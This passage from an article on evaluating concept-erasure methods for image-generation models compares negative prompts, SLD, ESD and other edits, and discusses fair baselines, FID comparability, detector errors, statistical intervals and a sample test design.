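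The same team used these trials to choose its short word lists, then used those lists as the targets for ESD, UCE and other weight edits. This may have favoured the negative prompt, because the words were chosen for how well they worked in one. A fairer comparison would give each method its own best wording, found with the same number of trials on prompts outside the final test. *Empty SPACE* reports that the best wording for nudity depends on both the model and the erasure method. In its tests, UCE kept the single word "nudity", while the paper's new method used more specific terms on larger models.

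A baseline's strongest setting isn't always its best. When Jain and colleagues raised the guidance scale of an ordinary negative prompt from 7.5 to 20, attack success rates rose on all three Ring-A-Bell sets, from 18 to 58 percent, from 28 to 49 percent and from 35 to 42 percent. A higher scale also amplifies whatever part of the attacker's prompt remains in the difference between the prompt and negative predictions. They reported only these two scales for the baseline, whereas they used held-out prompts to choose two settings per task for their own method.

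SLD has published strength settings, so the effect of tuning is easy to see. Chen and colleagues gave SLD, the negative prompt and the text-based weight edits the same 14 words for nudity, violence and horror. The table shows the share of unsafe images each method removed across four prompt sets, and its FID on 10,000 everyday captions.

| Method | Unsafe images removed (%) | FID (lower is better) |
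|---|---|---|
| ESD | 5 | 17.77 |
| SLD Medium | 58 | 24.02 |
| SalUn | 64 | 24.70 |
| Negative prompt | 72 | 26.32 |
| SLD Strong | 80 | 27.72 |
| SLD Max | 92 | 33.43 |
| MACE | 34 | 51.24 |

A paper that included only SLD Medium would report that the negative prompt removes more than SLD, and a paper that included only SLD Strong would report the opposite. But the methods that remove more also do more damage. If we interpolate linearly between Medium and Strong, SLD would remove about 72 percent at the negative prompt's FID, the same as the negative prompt removed. Neither is better in this test, because both make roughly the same trade-off between removal and damage, and SalUn is close to it too.

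MACE did worse than every SLD setting on both measures. ESD is harder to rank because it was tested at only one strength, which removed almost nothing. A comparison should run each method at several strengths, plot removal against damage, and compare how much the methods remove at the same level of damage.

### How often recent papers include a negative prompt

Several recent erasure papers have no negative-prompt baseline to tune. In *EraseFlow*, Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to denoise a forbidden prompt along the same path as a safe one, such as "fully dressed". They compared it with six weight-editing methods and SAFREE, but not with a negative prompt or SLD. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combined paraphrases of a concept with reference pictures of it, and compared their method only with five other erasure methods.

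The October 2026 studies by Ziv and Sharif and by Xiahou and colleagues also omitted negative prompts from their removal tests, even though both included slower models on which negative prompts work normally. The 2025 erasure benchmarks EraseBench (Amara and colleagues), SEE and M-ErasureBench omitted them too.

Two other papers include a negative-prompt baseline. Chen and colleagues list every word in their prompt. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) presents an erasure method for video models. It reports nudity in 55.5 percent of videos from the Wan2.2-5B model with a negative prompt, compared with 11.1 percent with the new method. Wording alone can produce gaps that large, so readers need the exact words and the guidance scale to interpret the results.

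Two of the nine papers compare against a negative prompt, and at least one of those two gives its wording. The nine papers show that a new erasure method can still appear in 2026 without a comparison to this simplest alternative. They weren't chosen at random, so we can't use them to estimate how common the omission is across the field.

### Running the old methods again

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves computing time, but that score may come from a different test. The table shows three published sets of FIDs for SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

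| Study | Images | Unmodified model | SLD Medium | SLD Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | 30,000 | 14.43 | 16.90 | 18.76 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 30,000 | 14.50 | 18.71 | 25.29 |
| Jain and colleagues | 10,000 | 16.71 | 21.17 | 28.75 |

Part of the spread comes from the test itself, since the unmodified model's score also differs between studies. Compared with the unmodified model, SLD Medium raised the FID by 4.2 points in the second study and 4.5 in the third, but by 2.5 in its developers' study. For SLD Max, the rises were 10.8, 12.0 and 4.3 points. The two outside teams roughly agree, and both found much more damage than the developers did.

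*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which presents a training-free method for flow models, points out that researchers have no agreed way to choose captions from COCO. Its tests use 10,000 captions for nudity but only 480 for objects and styles, with the FID averaged over 12 concepts. FID comes out too high when there are few images, and averaging reduces random variation but not this systematic error. FID scores from the same 480 captions can be compared with one another, but not with scores from 10,000.

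Spot checks help when researchers copy scores. Jain and colleagues reran the negative prompt to confirm the Ring-A-Bell figures they had copied for it. They reported no such check for ESD, and a later study contradicted the ESD score they had copied.

Rerunning a method can also show that its published results don't hold up elsewhere, as Jain and colleagues found with SAFREE. Different prompts may be part of the reason. Jain and colleagues note that the RECE and SAFREE papers used other versions of the Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompt sets because the originals weren't available yet.

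Their own P4D results may still mix versions of the prompt set. They describe a set of 151 prompts, and ESD's 9.27 percent is 14 out of 151. No whole number of prompts out of 151 gives UCE's 29.93 percent, but 44 out of 147 does, and the figures for RECE, MACE and SAFREE also fit 147. Four prompts are too few to change the ranking much, but readers should be able to find out which ones are missing.

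Two papers can both report results on I2P but use different sets of its prompts. Kusumba and colleagues used 142 prompts, and the unmodified model produced nudity on 94 percent of them. Jain and colleagues used all 4,703, and the rate was 18 percent. ESD therefore scores 13 percent in one paper and 3 percent in the other, and both results may be correct.

Copying results also spreads mistakes. In one table, Kusumba and colleagues give UCE a score of 60 and MACE a score of 36 for removing small details such as logos, but in another table they reverse the scores. Jain and colleagues swap the labels of the longest and shortest Ring-A-Bell sets between tables.

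Researchers can't always rerun every competing method. *VisualErase* (2026), which presents a method that learns from pairs of pictures, compares it with different methods in different tables because edited models are available only for some concepts. But a negative prompt needs no edited model, so this limitation doesn't justify leaving it out.

### Checking the detector

A detector makes two kinds of mistakes, and both affect the score:

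flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate in their SLD test at about 9 percent, the same as SLD Max's score. If the detectors also caught 90 percent of the unsafe images, the negative prompt's score of 18 percent would correspond to a true share of (0.18 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.09), or about 11 percent. SLD Strong's 13 percent would become 5 percent, and SLD Max's 9 percent would become zero. The raw scores would therefore understate SLD Max's lead over the negative prompt.

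A nudity detector's false-positive rate differs between methods. According to *VisualErase*, NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit images. SLD Medium tends to put a bikini on a nude figure, while a model edited with UCE may draw a landscape instead. The detector is far more likely to wrongly flag the bikini image than the landscape, so the raw score can penalise the method that kept more of the requested picture.

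The detector's confidence threshold can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one method leaves 10 images that the detector scores at 0.9, while another leaves 5 images at 0.9 and 15 at 0.5. The first method is better at a threshold of 0.45, with 10 flagged images to the second's 20, but worse at 0.6, with 10 to 5. To match earlier papers, Jain and colleagues used a threshold of 0.45 for most of their tests on Stable Diffusion and 0.6 for FLUX.1-dev, as well as two versions of NudeNet. This keeps each table consistent but makes it harder to compare one table with another.

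Disagreements between studies are hard to trace when several of these choices change at once. On 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the unmodified model scored 96 percent in the study by Jain and colleagues and 55 percent in the one by Kusumba and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.6. SAFREE scored 36 percent in the first study and 38 percent in the second, so it seems to remove 62 percent of the nudity in the first and 32 percent in the second. A stricter threshold could have lowered the unmodified model's score in the second study, but it should have lowered SAFREE's score too. The two studies may also have used different prompts, because *Empty SPACE* describes MMA-Diffusion as three separate sets of 1,000.

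Human labels can show how reliable a detector is. Chen and colleagues had three people label each of 8,015 images and used the majority label. Of the images people had labelled as horror, one classifier detected 16 percent, CLIP detected 48 percent, and a model that answers questions about pictures detected 95 percent. The team chose the question-answering model for its benchmark, but the published scores imply that about a quarter of the images this model flagged as horror weren't horror according to the human labels.

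Lee and colleagues expected false positives from NudeNet alone, so they added a multimodal language model as a second judge. A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, and only human labels can establish whether it does. Because the detectors' errors vary with the method that made the images, people need to label a random sample from each method without knowing which method made each image.

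A study that uses human ratings should also report ties separately, because counting them as wins can mislead. When Schramowski and colleagues asked people to compare image quality, 62 percent judged SLD Medium's images to be as good as the originals or better. The researchers concluded that users slightly prefer SLD, but the 62 percent includes every tie. If half the answers were ties, only 12 percent would have preferred SLD, and 38 percent would have preferred the original.

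### Counting the prompts

On the longest Ring-A-Bell prompts, the attack success rate was 17.89 percent with a negative prompt and 20.00 percent with ESD. The set has 95 prompts, so these figures stand for 17 images and 19 images. A 95 percent interval shows how much such a figure could vary by chance. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

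Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96. The formula gives (0.199 ± 0.080) / 1.040, or about 11 to 27 percent, for the negative prompt and about 13 to 29 percent for ESD.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. When both methods use the same prompts, a more sensitive test compares them only on the prompts where exactly one of them failed. Here, the result most favourable to the negative prompt would be two prompts on which only ESD failed and none on which only the negative prompt failed. If the methods were equally good, both prompts would favour the same method half the time, so even that result would be no evidence of a difference. If the true rates were 18 and 20 percent, each method would need about 6,000 separate prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

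Scores of zero also need confidence intervals. AdvUnlearn let through none of the 95 prompts, but its true rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. It also let through none of the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, which is much stronger evidence because the upper limit is about 0.4 percent.

Generating more images from the same prompts helps less than it seems to, because those images tend to succeed or fail together. The number of independent images that they are worth is roughly:

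total images / (1 + (images per prompt − 1) × correlation)

One of the sets that Chen and colleagues used has 30 prompts with 20 images each. If the correlation between images from the same prompt is 0.5, the 600 images give about as much information as 57 independent images, since 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 57.

Small samples also make it hard to choose settings. Li and colleagues tested how many paraphrases their method needs to erase guns. An attack succeeded 12 percent of the time with 20 paraphrases, 20 percent with 40, and 2 percent at their chosen setting. They suggest that extra paraphrases add redundancy. But all three rates are multiples of 2 percent, as they would be with 50 test prompts. In that case, the difference between 12 and 20 percent is only four images. If they chose the setting using the same prompts, the 2 percent rate is probably too low.

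### A worked design

A company that hosts Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large might want to know whether a weight edit would block more nudity than a negative prompt. Its users control only the prompt, so it can compare the two methods using prompts alone. A company that planned to publish the weights would need a test that includes learned embeddings and fine-tuning.

Before generating any images, the researchers write down the hypothesis that users' attempts to get around the defence succeed at least five percentage points less often with ESD than with the best negative prompt, and that ESD does no more damage to harmless images. They test the unmodified model, an ordinary negative prompt, an anchored one, SLD at all four strengths, ESD at several strengths, and a filter.

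The researchers give each method 20 trials on 100 development prompts to find its best wording and strength. They then plot removal against damage, choose the setting that removes the most while raising the FID by no more than two points, and leave it unchanged from then on.

The final test has three groups of 500 prompts. The first group names nudity directly or paraphrases it. Paraphrases matter because an edit can work much better on the word it was trained on than on related terms. After Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with ESD, CLIP still recognised the concept in 14 percent of images for "cat" and 47 percent for "British Shorthair". The second group consists of innocent-looking prompts that sometimes produce nudity. The third group comes from an adaptive attack, which starts from the same 500 requests for every method, with the same number of attempts and no access to the weights.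 All methods use the same seeds and produce one image per prompt.

In a fair comparison, researchers count both the unsafe images that risky prompts produce and the safe images that match the rest of the request. They compute FID and CLIP scores on the same 10,000 COCO captions for every method, and count refusals. They also test swimwear, medical illustrations and classical sculpture, where damage is most likely. They classify the images with a detector other than the filter and report results at several thresholds. Three people label 200 random images per method without knowing which method made each one. That sample size gives a margin of error of at most seven percentage points.

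The sample size depends on how often the two methods give different results on the same prompt. With *d* for that share and *g* for the smallest difference worth detecting, an 80 percent chance of detecting it requires about:

*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

Suppose attacks succeed on 15 percent of prompts against the negative prompt and 10 percent against ESD. If only the negative prompt fails on 10 percent of prompts and only ESD fails on 5 percent, then the disagreement rate *d* is 0.15 and the gap *g* is 0.05. The formula gives about 470 prompts, so 500 is enough. If the methods instead disagree on 25 percent of the development prompts, with the same gap, the test needs about 780.

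The team publishes the exact wording, the prompts, the seeds and the result for every prompt, so that others can add a method to the comparison without copying averages. If ESD is two points better, with a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 5, the company still won't know whether the edit is worth the work and should test more prompts before deciding.
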